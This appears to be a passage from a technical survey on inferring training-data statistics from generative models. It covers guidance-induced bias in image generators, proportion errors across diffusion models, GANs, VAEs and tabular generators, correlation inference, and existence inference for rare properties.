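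Actual samples don't follow the sharpened distribution exactly. Pfrommer and colleagues calculated the actual distribution for an idealised case in which the prompted images form several groups and the unprompted model blurs them into one. Their equations imply that in one dimension, with two well-separated groups, a guidance strength of 3 would shrink a 30% minority to about 18%, whereas the sharpened distribution would give 7%. In the earlier one-number example, the drop to 18% corresponds to moving the boundary from 0.52 to 0.91. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that weaker groups are lost early in sampling and variety within each group is lost near the end, and suggests using less guidance at both stages.

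Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the ten digits, and trained a class-conditional model on them. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the widening between the two lowest settings.

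They also tested an older method, classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the sampling. On CelebA, varying the guidance strength from 0 to 13 moved the share of women by 20.6 percentage points among faces generated as smiling, and by 39.2 among those generated as blond. In the digit experiment, they used one diffusion model with two classifiers that had learned opposite colour biases, and the model's output shifted in opposite directions. A skewed count can therefore come from the classifier, even if the diffusion model has learned the right proportions.

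For FLUX.2, a text-to-image model from 2025, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across 33 occupations as the guidance setting went from 1 to 5 (the default is 4). Someone with only the samples may not know which setting produced them. An observer with access to the model could turn guidance off, which would reduce image quality somewhat, or sample at several settings and use the results to estimate the share without guidance. The second approach may be feasible because the share at low guidance predicted 88% to 96% of the variation in the share at high guidance across the text-to-image models that Kim and colleagues tested.

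Such an estimate would be hard to check on recent models. In FLUX.2, as guidance increased, the share of women tended to fall in occupations that were less than about 63% women at low guidance and to rise in those above that level. The turning point for Stable Diffusion 3 was 61%. Kim and colleagues infer that both models generate women more often than men when the prompt is empty, which is surprising because men outnumber women in LAION-400M and other web collections. The developers may have rebalanced the images or changed the training objective, but they have not published their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the skew reflects the data.

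## Diffusion models, GANs and VAEs compared

Separate studies of GANs and diffusion models give overlapping results. On CelebA, the share of men in samples from Zhou and colleagues' GANs differed from the share in the training data by 2.4 percentage points on average. For Hu and Pang's four diffusion models, the difference was between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The two teams used different training sets, classifiers and sample sizes, so comparing their figures can't establish which family reproduces proportions better. Luo and colleagues (2024) appear to be the only researchers to have run the same attack on all three families. The diffusion models reproduced the proportions clearly better, but the GANs were fairly weak and only one VAE was tested.

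### The same attack on six models

Luo and colleagues trained six models on each of three datasets, using 6,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels for each model. The target property was being a 0 among digits below five (MNIST), male among smiling faces (CelebA), or aged 18 to 20 (AFAD), and half the relevant training images had it. They then counted how many of 200 generated images had the property, once with a classifier trained for the task and once with CLIP. The table gives the errors in percentage points, with the trained classifier first and CLIP second.

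| Model | Family | MNIST | CelebA | AFAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Diffusion | 4.3 / 1.2 | 5.6 / 4.2 | 5.5 / 10.7 |
| NCSN | Diffusion | 7.3 / 6.0 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 8.3 / 4.0 |
| SDEM | Diffusion | 5.3 / 8.5 | 2.4 / 1.2 | 10.2 / 8.7 |
| SNGAN | GAN | 29.2 / 20.3 | 11.4 / 16.6 | 14.4 / 9.8 |
| SSGAN | GAN | 4.5 / 9.5 | 9.1 / 12.9 | 10.0 / 12.3 |
| RHVAE | VAE | 13.6 / 13.1 | 20.1 / 18.9 | 17.9 / 20.0 |

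With the trained classifiers, the errors average 5.5 points for diffusion models, 13.1 for GANs and 17.2 for the VAE. CLIP gives almost the same averages (5.2, 13.6 and 17.3), so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of classifier.

Chance can't explain the gaps either. Even with a perfect generator and a perfect classifier, an estimate from 200 samples would be off by 2.8 points on average. Luo and colleagues report averages over ten attacks, and NCSN's error of 0.4 points on CelebA is too small to be the average of ten such errors. They probably averaged the ten estimates before comparing the result with 50%, in which case chance accounts for only about 0.9 points. But the ten attacks likely all used the same trained model, and if so, the averages don't show how much retraining would change the result.

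Classifier error accounts for part of the AFAD column. The classifier misses young faces more often than it mislabels older ones, so it would label 45% of a perfect generator's samples as young when the true share is 50%. The diffusion models' average error was 8.0 points, compared with 5 for this perfect generator.

The ranking is less consistent for individual models. On CelebA, every diffusion model beat every GAN with both classifiers. But on MNIST, SSGAN's 4.5 points with the trained classifier matched the diffusion models, and on AFAD, SNGAN did slightly better than DDPM with CLIP as the classifier. SSGAN averaged 7.9 points over the three datasets with trained classifiers, not far above the diffusion average. Much of the GANs' poor results comes from SNGAN, especially its result on MNIST.

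That SNGAN had suffered mode collapse, and about 80% of the digits it generated were 0s. With the trained classifier, the measured error was almost exactly the 30 points this collapse produced. CLIP's error was smaller, at 20 points, but probably because it missed some of the 0s, so it does not indicate a better attack. The GAN objective penalises mode collapse only weakly, but collapse is not inevitable, since SSGAN trained on the same digits without it.

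Luo and colleagues also deliberately skewed the training data so that a classifier trained on the generated faces would link gender with smiling. The gap between how often the classifier labelled men and women as smiling grew by 33 points with DDPM's images, 24 with SNGAN's and 22 with the VAE's.

### Why VAEs distort proportions

The VAE had the largest average error, and blur is the most obvious possible cause. Luo and colleagues mention that VAEs fail to capture fine visual details, which a classifier may need. When the true share is 50%, though, blur causes an error only if the classifier mislabels more faces in one direction than the other, because evenly split mistakes cancel out. For example, if the generator produced equal numbers of men and women, but 40% of the faces were too blurred to judge and the classifier labelled all of those as women, it would report 30% men, which is 20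 points too low.

The trained classifier and CLIP are very different models, yet their errors on the VAE's images differ by at most 2.1 points on each dataset. Either both models are biased in the same direction on blurred images, or the VAE generated the wrong proportions. Hand-labeling a few hundred images might have shown which explanation is correct.

There is a good reason why a VAE could generate the wrong proportions. During training, its decoder sees codes that the encoder made from real examples. Over $n$ training examples, those codes have the distribution

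$$q(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_\phi(z|x_i).$$

During sampling, the codes come from the simple distribution $p(z)$ instead. This distribution can give high probability to regions with few training codes, a mismatch that *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) calls the hole problem. The decoder was trained on few codes from these regions, so its output there can be poor.

The mismatch can also change the proportions in regions where the decoder is well trained. Suppose each code is a single number, and codes above 0.39 decode to men and the rest to women. If half the training codes are above 0.39, the decoder is trained on equal numbers of men and women. But sampling draws codes from a standard bell curve, which has only 35% of its probability above 0.39, so 35% of the samples will be men.

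The VAE's objective penalises this mismatch only lightly. Averaged over the training set, its KL term includes the divergence from $q(z)$ to $p(z)$, which is at least 0.047 in this example. The reconstruction term sums errors over 3,072 colour values for a 32 by 32 pixel image, so a slight improvement in reconstruction can easily outweigh the penalty for the mismatch.

*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) reports that VAEs failed to match the two distributions on coloured digits, CelebA and CIFAR-10, even with several choices of encoder and decoder distribution. The experiments examined the codes and image quality but didn't measure the share of men or of any digit. Luo and colleagues didn't measure the mismatch in their VAE, so it is unknown how much the mismatch contributed to the 17-point error.

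Diffusion models largely avoid the problem because they have no encoder to learn and their noisiest training images have nearly the same distribution as the pure noise that sampling starts from.

### Is it the family or the quality of the model?

Luo and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' advantage to better coverage and better image quality. They give no FID scores, so their results don't show whether the models with the best images also had the smallest errors. Their choice of models to compare also matters. The GANs, SNGAN and SSGAN, date from 2018 and 2019, and researchers have since built much stronger ones. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) describes one that gets a better FID than EDM, a strong diffusion model, on FFHQ faces 64 pixels wide, with less than half as many parameters. The VAE, RHVAE, was also unusual. It comes from *Data Augmentation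 in High Dimensional Low Sample Size Setting* (2021), which uses it to generate extra examples for very small datasets.

The ranking reverses when the GAN is strong and the diffusion model is weak. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) compared StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN designed for limited data, with a light version of the diffusion model ADM, both trained on sets of 300 to 10,000 faces, half of them Black and half white. The GAN generated nearly equal shares of Black and white faces at every training set size. The diffusion model produced too many white faces, and the imbalance was most extreme with 5,000 and 10,000 training images. At those two sizes, its FIDs for the two groups were between 89 and 106, compared with 17 to 28 for the GAN.

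The diffusion model also exaggerated the white majority in its training data. In a larger training set, 57% of the faces were white, but 66% of the faces the model generated after training on it were white. The race classifier was 97% accurate on real faces, so the generator probably caused most of that increase, unless the classifier was much less accurate on the diffusion model's poor images.

A low FID didn't always mean accurate proportions, however. With only 300 training images, the diffusion model had much lower FIDs than the GAN, probably because it was copying training images. It still produced mostly women after training on equal numbers of men and women from FFHQ. Perera and Patel found that it copied some images more often than others. Memorising the training set therefore doesn't guarantee accurate proportions, which makes copying a less complete explanation for the very small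 errors of Hu and Pang's VPSDE models.

Zhang and colleagues found BigGAN less accurate than a large diffusion model of similar image quality. BigGAN's errors were also about as large as those of a small diffusion model, even though BigGAN scored better on image quality, so quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Model family alone can't explain the results either, because the small and large diffusion models differed in accuracy.

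In a second comparison, Luo and colleagues stopped training their diffusion models early. After 600 of the usual 1,500 passes through the CelebA training data, the average error was 4.6 points, based on 1,000 samples per model. After 800 or more passes, it was between 1.4 and 3.7. Even the models stopped at 600 passes had a lower average error than the fully trained GANs, which averaged 12.5 points on the same dataset with 200 samples. These diffusion models seem to have learned the proportions before they learned to generate faces well.

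Image quality therefore explains the worst failures better than it explains the differences between good models. Samples from a collapsed GAN or a badly trained diffusion model can have statistics far from those of the training data, and the model type alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Among models that produce good images, the remaining error depends on the particular model and how its owner trained it. Diffusion training seems to make large errors less likely, since it still worked well when Luo and colleagues stopped it early, but Perera and Patel's results show that large errors can still occur.

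### What coverage scores add

Studies of coverage compare many more models, but they measure something broader than a single named property. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reported that diffusion models covered more of the data than the best GANs at similar image quality. Salvy and colleagues found the same ranking with their Clipped Coverage metric on all four datasets they tested.

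*CADMA* (2026) introduces a score that accounts for proportions more directly. Like the older Coverage metric, it draws a ball around each real image, but it then pairs each real image with at most one generated image inside its ball and uses no generated image twice. The score is the largest share of real images that can be paired this way. If half the real faces are men but only 5% of the generated ones are, and men's faces pair only with men's, the score can't exceed 0.55. The table gives the range of scores for each family, excluding hybrids and other kinds of model.

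| Dataset | Diffusion | GANs | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 to 0.83 (six models) | 0.46 to 0.57 (three) | – |
| FFHQ | 0.61 (one) | 0.19 to 0.56 (six) | 0.42 (one) |
| LSUN Bedroom | 0.44 to 0.69 (three) | 0.11 to 0.47 (two) | – |

The best diffusion model scores highest on each dataset, but the families' scores overlap on ImageNet and LSUN Bedroom. On LSUN Bedroom, the original StyleGAN from 2019 scored 0.47, compared with 0.44 for DDPM. A consistency model, which is related to diffusion models but generates images in very few steps, scored only 0.29. Faster sampling may therefore reduce the coverage that makes diffusion models useful to an observer.

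The VAE's result on FFHQ also suggests that blur doesn't explain everything. Of the nine models tested on that dataset, the VAE scored highest for realistic images but also had the strongest tendency to produce too many images of the same kinds.

These comparisons cover models from 2019 to 2023. *CADMA* used generated images from the same public collection as Salvy and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be. Models within a family can also differ greatly on specialised data. *M3-Score* (2026) compared generated brain scans with real ones and found that a DDPM covered 38% of the real distribution, while WDM-3D, another diffusion model, covered 0.2%. A held-out set of real scans covered 97%.

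A model with a low coverage score can still reproduce a proportion in its training data accurately. StyleGAN2-ADA scored only 0.28 on FFHQ, the second lowest of the nine models, yet Maluleke and colleagues found that the same kind of GAN preserved the share of Black faces in that dataset. Coverage scores are therefore more useful for warning of possible collapse than for estimating the error in a particular proportion.

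### Why membership leakage can rank the families differently

Models that reveal more about individual records don't necessarily reveal more about proportions. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compares membership inference on GANs and diffusion models trained on MNIST with differential privacy. The strength of differential privacy depends on a number, $\varepsilon$, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The comparison includes a standard GAN and an "adaptive" one that adjusts how often the discriminator trains. The table gives the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, with the FID in brackets.

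| Privacy setting | Standard GAN | Adaptive GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 (5.1) | – | 0.75 (3.1) |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.53 (39.7) | 0.51 (18.6) | 0.60 (14.1) |
| $\varepsilon = 5$ | 0.50 (101.8) | 0.49 (34.1) | 0.55 (30.2) |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.49 (183.2) | 0.48 (73.2) | 0.52 (72.9) |

Without privacy protection, the attack's AUCs on the GANs and the diffusion model were nearly equal. With protection, the attack on the GANs soon did no better than guessing, while the diffusion model still leaked a little. Worse images don't fully explain why the GANs leaked less, since the adaptive GAN and the diffusion model had similar FIDs at the two strongest privacy settings.

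Sebag and colleagues explain the gap by how much one training record can affect each model. In a private GAN, only the discriminator sees real data, and the generator learns from its feedback. A diffusion model learns from the real images directly, and the version they used weights the error at noise level $\sigma$ by

$$\lambda(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the spread of the data itself. Noise at a tenth of that spread gets about 50 times as much weight as noise equal to it. Lightly noised images still contain the details of individual records, so the heavy weight makes the model more sensitive to each one. Sebag and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attacker's advantage and argue that it is much higher for diffusion models. A higher limit doesn't prove a larger leak, though, so the case rests mainly on the experiment,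 which covers only handwritten digits.

The attack also needs access to the model, because it scores each candidate record with the GAN's discriminator or the diffusion model's denoising loss. Someone who has only synthetic images can't compute either score, and an owner who shares a GAN's generator doesn't need to share its discriminator.

Membership inference works when a model behaves differently on the records it trained on than on similar records it never saw. Estimating a proportion by counting samples only requires the model to reproduce the overall mix of its training data, which it can do without memorizing any particular record. If 30% of the training faces were men, a generator could produce 30% men even when it is almost impossible to tell whether a given person was in the training data. Conversely, a model trained on 6,000 faces that keeps reproducing the same ten exposes those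 ten people, but counting its samples reveals little about the other 5,990.

In diffusion models, the two leaks may come from different parts of training. Broad features, including many of the properties that observers count, start to form at heavy noise, while the extra sensitivity that Sebag and colleagues describe comes from light noise. Their experiment can't test this because they measured only membership, and their GANs generate whichever digit the user requests, so the user chooses the mix of digits in the output.

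## Tabular data: marginals, correlations and small groups

Counting a property in a table usually involves no classifier error, because the property is a column or a threshold on one. Sampling error is also very small, because tabular generators can quickly produce tens of thousands of rows, and with 50,000 rows the standard error of a proportion is at most 0.22 percentage points. Almost all the remaining error comes from the generator, so tables are the cleanest test of whether a generator reproduces its training proportions.

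Buyers of synthetic tables also want those proportions to be right. Statisticians call the distribution of a single column a marginal, and evaluations of synthetic tables routinely score how well the marginals match. For numeric columns, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance,

$$d = \max_x \big|F(x) - \tilde F(x)\big|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of real values at or below $x$ and $\tilde F(x)$ is the same share in the synthetic column. They subtract it from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. For categories, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares.

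Both distances also limit the error in an observer's count. If the KS distance for credit scores is 0.03, the share of customers under 600 in the synthetic data, or under any other threshold, is within 3 percentage points of the true share. Total variation distance gives the same guarantee for any set of categories. A vendor who publishes a score of 97% for a column therefore tells outsiders how far off their counts can be, which someone counting generated faces would not know.

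According to *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026), vendors promote both this statistical fidelity and the fact that no synthetic record belongs to a real person. The usual checks, such as searching for exact copies of training records, do not limit what an outsider can infer about the distribution.

### Twelve proportions from three tables

Hu and Pang trained TabDDPM on the Adult census table, the Churn bank table and Cardio, a table of 70,000 patient records. They then counted 12 properties in the generated rows.

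| Table | Property | Training share | Generated share | Absolute error, in points | Error relative to the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Male | 67.05% | 67.43% | 0.38 | 0.6% |
| Adult | Under 30 | 29.81% | 29.46% | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| Adult | Black | 9.64% | 8.88% | 0.76 | 7.9% |
| Adult | Divorced | 13.61% | 13.72% | 0.11 | 0.8% |
| Adult | Works for local government | 6.42% | 6.09% | 0.33 | 5.1% |
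| Churn | Male | 54.47% | 56.16% | 1.69 | 3.1% |
| Churn | Under 30 | 16.75% | 16.64% | 0.11 | 0.7% |
| Churn | Lives in Germany | 25.20% | 25.71% | 0.51 | 2.0% |
| Churn | Credit score under 600 | 30.19% | 29.42% | 0.77 | 2.6% |
| Cardio | Male | 34.87% | 34.50% | 0.37 | 1.1% |
| Cardio | 50 or older | 69.34% | 69.18% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| Cardio | Smoker | 8.84% | 7.84% | 1.00 | 11.3% |

The average absolute error is about half a point, compared with 2.9 points for Zhou and colleagues' tabular GAN on a different census table. The counts would also inform someone who had never seen the data. Men make up two thirds of Adult and about a third of Cardio, so assuming an even split would give errors of 17 and 15 points. Researchers set the proportions by hand in the face experiments, but not in these datasets.

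Hu and Pang report a worst error below 2 points, which is true only of the 12 properties in that list. In discussing defences, they also report the share of every racial group in Adult and every country in Churn, and two of those errors exceed 2 points. The share of white people rose from 85.34% to 88.15% (2.81 points), and the share of customers in Spain fell from 25.16% to 22.99% (2.17 points).

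### What absolute error hides

The full figures for race in Adult, with the dataset's own categories, show where the extra white people came from:

| Group | Training share | Generated share | Absolute error, in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.34% | 88.15% | 2.81 | +3% |
| Black | 9.64% | 8.88% | 0.76 | −8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.21% | 1.90% | 1.31 | −41% |
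| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.98% | 0.62% | 0.36 | −37% |
| Other | 0.83% | 0.45% | 0.38 | −46% |

The error for the smallest group, 0.38 percentage points, is the same as the error for men in Adult, but it is nearly half of the group's true share, compared with less than 1% for men. A small absolute error means little at this scale, because even a blind guess of 0% would be off by only 0.83 points. In a hospital with 40,000 patients, the same error would mean that the synthetic data showed 180 people with a rare disease instead of 332.

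With 50,000 rows, the standard error for a group of this size is only 0.04 points, so chance does not explain the loss. A standard quality score would not reveal the problem either. The race column would score 97.2%, because its total variation distance is 0.028, even though three of the five groups have lost between 37% and 46% of their members.

A loss function is not much more sensitive to errors in small groups. The KL divergence from the real shares to the generated ones is about 0.007, less than a third of the 0.022 for a generator that produces 40% men instead of 30%. Training that minimises this kind of error therefore puts little pressure on the generator to correct the small groups.

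Across the three tables, all six groups with a training share below 10% were underrepresented in the samples. An observer who knew this could adjust a low count upwards, but the losses ranged from 5% to 46%, so it would be hard to know by how much. Many properties of interest also combine several columns, and these combinations soon become rare as columns are added. If gender, race and marital status were independent in Adult, divorced Black men would make up 0.9% of the table.

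### Are the proportions built into the generator?

Some generators are given the proportions instead of having to learn them. The clearest example is CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables, which Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues introduced in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (2019). They designed it to deal with uneven categories, because a discriminator can hardly detect that a rare category is missing. In 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns in their eight datasets, one category filled more than 90% of the rows. Most of those columns are pixels from handwritten digits, so the count is a poor guide to customer records, but the detection problem applies to both.

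CTGAN gives its generator random noise and a condition that the generated row should meet, such as having Germany in the country column. Each training step picks a categorical column at random and then a category from that column, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's count. If three categories appear 9,000, 900 and 100 times in 10,000 rows, training picks them 44%, 33% and 22% of the time, so the rarest comes up 22 times as often as its 1% share of the rows. The training loss penalizes the generator when a row doesn't meet the condition.

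If CTGAN issued instructions in those proportions after training, rare categories would be far too common in its output. Xu and colleagues instead recover the original distribution with

$$P(\text{row}) = \sum_k P_G(\text{row} \mid D = k)\,P(D = k),$$

where $D$ is the chosen column, $P_G$ is what the generator has learned and $P(D=k)$ is the real share of category $k$. A CTGAN that follows this formula needs the training shares in order to generate anything. They are numbers supplied to the model, and someone who received the model itself could probably read them without generating a single row.

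Even so, the formula fixes the share only for the column that supplies the instruction, and the generator fills in the others. Suppose eight categorical columns supply the instruction equally often, and a group makes up 1% of the training data. If the generator produces that group only 0.5% of the time when the instruction concerns another column, the group's overall share of the samples will be about 0.56%.

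Software can also depart from the formula. CTGAN's public code has a function, `sample_original_condvec`, that draws the instructions. A user reported on GitHub that it builds them incorrectly because an array it relies on contains only zeros. If the user was right, rows from that version might not follow the shares in the training data.

TVAE, a VAE for tables from the same paper, has no such instruction, so its proportions can be wrong for the same reason as an image VAE's. The SDV software package includes both models. According to its *conditional sampling* page, when a user requests rows with a particular value, SDV generates rows without restricting that value and discards those that don't match. A rare value takes many attempts, so the time a request takes could give a rough indication of how common the value is.

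*Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) notes that both models can lose rare categories altogether. To restore them, the paper identifies the missing categories, retrains only the upper layers of the network on rows that contain them, and adds the resulting samples to the file. Combined with a filter that replaces synthetic rows too close to real ones, this reduced the divergence between real and synthetic category shares by up to 36%. Predictive models trained on the repaired data performed within about 1% of those trained on the original synthetic data. An owner who makes this repair for buyers also gives an observer a more accurate count of the small groups.

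Language models can also generate tables, and their prompts may include statistics of the real data. Byun and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B the column names, real example rows and a statistical summary of each column. The models did not always follow the summary. On the four tables where Llama leaked most about individual rows, its average score for matching columns was 0.380 with the summary and 0.365 without it, where 1 is perfect. On one of those tables, lowering the temperature, which makes a language model's choices less random, concentrated the generated values in the middle of a column and made rare values rarer.

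The same study covered CTGAN, TVAE, the diffusion model TabDiff and TabPFN v2. TabPFN v2 is a network pre-trained on many artificial tables, and it fills in a new row one column at a time. Models that matched the columns better generally leaked more about which rows were in the training set, although CTGAN and GPT-4o mini had moderate quality and leaked relatively little. Each model worked from only 32 to 128 real rows, so the study can't show whether newer generators would match TabDDPM's average error of half a point on tables with thousands of rows.

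### Medians, means and business volumes

An observer can also infer medians and other quantiles from a synthetic table about as reliably as shares, because the KS distance limits their error too. At a distance of 0.03, the synthetic median lies between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the real column.

Means are less reliable, because the error in a mean can be as large as the KS distance times the range of the column. For credit scores between 0 and 1,000, a distance of 0.03 allows an error of up to 30 points. For account balances between 0 and 10 million, it allows an error of up to 300,000, which could be many times the true average. A handful of very rich customers can hold much of a bank's deposits, and a generator can miss them while keeping the KS distance very small.

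A total, such as a bank's deposits, also depends on the number of customers. The synthetic file does not reveal that number, because the publisher decides how many rows to generate. But many companies announce how many customers they have, and an observer can multiply that number by the average balance in the file to estimate total deposits.

Companies that run computer networks worry that sharing data will reveal business secrets. *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes operators who refuse to share even with partners who could help them, such as an equipment vendor that needs traffic records to tune its products. Lin, Jain and colleagues built DoppelGANger, a GAN that produces synthetic records of this kind. Each record combines fixed details, such as a customer's location or internet provider, with measurements over time, such as the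 number of bytes sent.

DoppelGANger is designed to reproduce traffic volumes accurately. Traffic differs so much between customers that ordinary GANs suffer severe mode collapse. DoppelGANger therefore generates a minimum and maximum for each series separately, then generates a curve between 0 and 1 and rescales it to that range. It also generates the fixed attributes of each series first, such as the provider, and feeds them to the measurement generator at every step so that the traffic matches the provider. Across several datasets and uses, its fidelity was up to 43% better than that of the baseline models.

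One intended use is to study trends and find shortcomings in existing systems. An operator may well regard those shortcomings as secret, in which case a statistic that reveals them to a vendor is also a leak. Lin and colleagues suggest that generating the fixed details separately could let an owner hide selected ones, but they say they have not solved the privacy problem.

### Correlations

A correlation can also reveal how a company does business. Suppose a bank lends to people on low incomes only if they have excellent credit scores. Income and credit score may rise together in the population, yet be negatively correlated among the bank's customers. A competitor who noticed this in the bank's synthetic data could guess the lending rule. Many other correlations, such as the link between smoking and lung disease, are general knowledge.

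The most detailed study of leaked correlations concerns classifiers, not generators. In *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2021) asked whether a model trained to predict $Y$ from inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveals the correlation between the two inputs. Their observer knows the distribution of each column and how strongly each input correlates with $Y$, and must decide whether the unknown correlation is negative (below −1/3), low, or positive (1/3 or above).

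Some of the answer follows from geometry alone. If the inputs' correlations with $Y$ are $a$ and $b$, the correlation between the inputs must lie in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, the range is 0.62 to 1, so the answer must be "positive". With $a = b = 0.5$, the range is −0.5 to 1, and all three answers are possible. Across all possible values of $a$ and $b$, an observer who used only this reasoning was right 56.0% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

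To exploit the model, the observer generates 5,000 artificial datasets that agree with the known facts but differ in the unknown correlation. The observer trains a shadow model on each, records its predictions on 100 artificial inputs, and trains another classifier to infer the correlation from those predictions. Accuracy was 95.6% when the target was a logistic regression and 82.3% when it was a small neural network, compared with the 56.0% the observer could have achieved without any model. When neither input was strongly related to $Y$, the logistic regression had learned little about them, and accuracy fell to 47.2%.

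In the version published in 2024, Creţu and colleagues argue that such a leak can harm individuals as well as the owner. For example, a model that scores depression might reveal that patients in the inner city are more likely to have used illegal drugs. They also used the inferred correlations to guess sensitive details about particular people better than earlier attacks had.

An observer with a synthetic table can compute the correlation between two columns directly, with one line of code. For roughly bell-shaped data with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error with 500 rows is about 0.04, so the estimate is much more precise than a choice between three ranges that are each 0.67 wide. However, the generator may not have preserved the correlation in the training data. Evaluations also score this, but a model can match every column separately and still get the relationships between them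 wrong. The repair by Yavo and colleagues improved a combined measure of those relationships by 10% to 14%, so the original samples had lost some of them.

### Statistics within a small group

Relationships between columns matter most when an observer wants to know about one group, such as the share of graduates among Black men. A synthetic table can have the correct overall share of graduates and still be badly wrong about that group. Suppose the data has ten white people for every Black person, and 20% of the white people and 40% of the Black people have some property. A generator that doesn't reproduce the link between race and the property will assign it to both groups at the overall rate of 21.8%. The overall rate is then correct and the rate for white people is only 1.8 percentage points too high, but the rate for Black people is 18.2 points too low.

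Andrey and colleagues measured this effect on nearly 490,000 US survey records from the five most populous states, with about ten white people for every Black person. Their generators are probabilistic graphical models, which choose a limited set of direct links between columns and derive all other dependencies from them. The table gives the total variation distance within each group, averaged over single columns and multiplied by 100, for generators without differential privacy. The first figure is for one model trained on everyone, and the second is for separate models trained on each group.

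| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1.36 / 0.30 | 1.53 / 0.30 | 6.84 / 0.49 | 5.99 / 0.44 |
| GreedyBayes (up to four links into a column) | 1.39 / 0.24 | 1.51 / 0.25 | 5.73 / 1.46 | 5.45 / 0.77 |
| MST | 2.95 / 0.24 | 2.66 / 0.25 | 9.18 / 0.85 | 9.42 / 0.81 |

With one model for everybody, the errors for Black people were three to five times as large as those for white people. The shared model had too few links to describe every group, so it mostly described the majority. A shortage of data was not the main problem, since the survey has over 40,000 Black respondents and separate models cut the errors sharply using the same records.

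The errors also grow as an observer combines more columns. For AIM trained on everybody, the average distance for Black men rose from 6.8 for single columns to 12.0 for pairs and 32.0 for combinations of four. The figures for white men were 1.4, 3.2 and 12.2. Separate models reduced the four-column figure for Black men, but only to 19.9, because each combination of four columns covers few people.

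In experiments on artificial data, Andrey and colleagues varied the causes of inaccuracy one at a time. Shrinking a group from half the records to a tenth made its synthetic version less accurate. Making the relationships between its columns more complicated had the same effect, at least for generators too simple to represent them. The synthetic version was even less accurate when a group had both disadvantages.

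Training separate models also affects property inference, because the generator must store each group's size to set how many rows to draw from each model. Without differential privacy, it uses the exact training shares, so the owner has put the proportions into the generator directly, as in CTGAN. This may prevent the kind of shrinkage that TabDDPM showed for race in Adult, but only for the groups that the owner separated.

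Andrey and colleagues did not test GANs, VAEs or diffusion models. They expect the same causes to matter in those models but to be harder to identify, because the relationships a deep network can represent are not explicit.

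## Detecting whether a rare kind of example was in the training set

Sometimes a group's presence in the training data is itself secret, regardless of the group's size. Existence inference determines whether the training set contained any example with a given property, such as a photograph of a particular model of car. It requires only some other pictures of that model, rather than the specific photograph that a membership test would need.

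Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind QuanText, introduced this attack for image generators in *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*. They argue that detecting whether a property is present matters mainly when very few examples have it. Anyone would expect a collection of faces to include women, but learning that it includes a particular person could matter a great deal.

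### Why counting fails

Suppose 0.05% of the training images show a certain car and the generator reproduces that share exactly. The chance that 500 samples contain no such car is $(1-0.0005)^{500}$, or about 78%, so finding none is very weak evidence that the car was absent from the training set. An observer needs about 6,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Drawing 6,000 samples is usually easy, but the property classifier's errors can hide the rare examples. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the other cars, 10,000 samples will give about 100 false matches and five true ones. The number of false matches varies by about ten from batch to batch by chance, so five true matches would not stand out. Correcting the count would require knowing the false positive rate to much better than 0.05 percentage points.

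The generator may also fail to produce a rare kind of example that was in its training set. TabDDPM lost up to 46% of its smallest groups. A face generator mostly produces new people, so it may never generate a recognisable picture of someone it trained on, even if it reuses something like that person's eyes.

With tabular data, a single synthetic record can sometimes show that a rare category was in the training set. If the software builds its list of categories from the training data, a synthetic patient with a rare diagnosis shows that at least one real patient had it. This inference fails if the list comes from a standard codebook, which may include diagnoses that no patient in the training data had. In either case, the absence of a diagnosis from the synthetic file doesn't show that it was absent from the training data.

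### Looking for a resemblance

Wang and colleagues' method looks for traces of the property instead of complete examples. The observer collects a few reference images with the property (three to five in the main experiments), gathers thousands of unrelated images, and draws 10,000 samples from the target model.

A network then turns every image into a vector. It learns from triplets of a base image, an image with the same property, and an image with a different property. Training moves the vectors of the two matching images closer together and pushes the third image's vector away. To search for Alice, the network has to be good at telling people apart in general, so an existing face-recognition network works even if it has never seen her.

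Let $s_{ag}$ be the cosine similarity between reference image $a$ and generated image $g$. The score for the property is

$$S = \sum_{a}\;\sum_{g \,\in\, \text{top } K} \Big[\text{softmax}_g(s_{ag}) - \alpha\,\mathcal{N}\big(s_{ag};\,\mu_g,\sigma_g^2\big)\Big].$$

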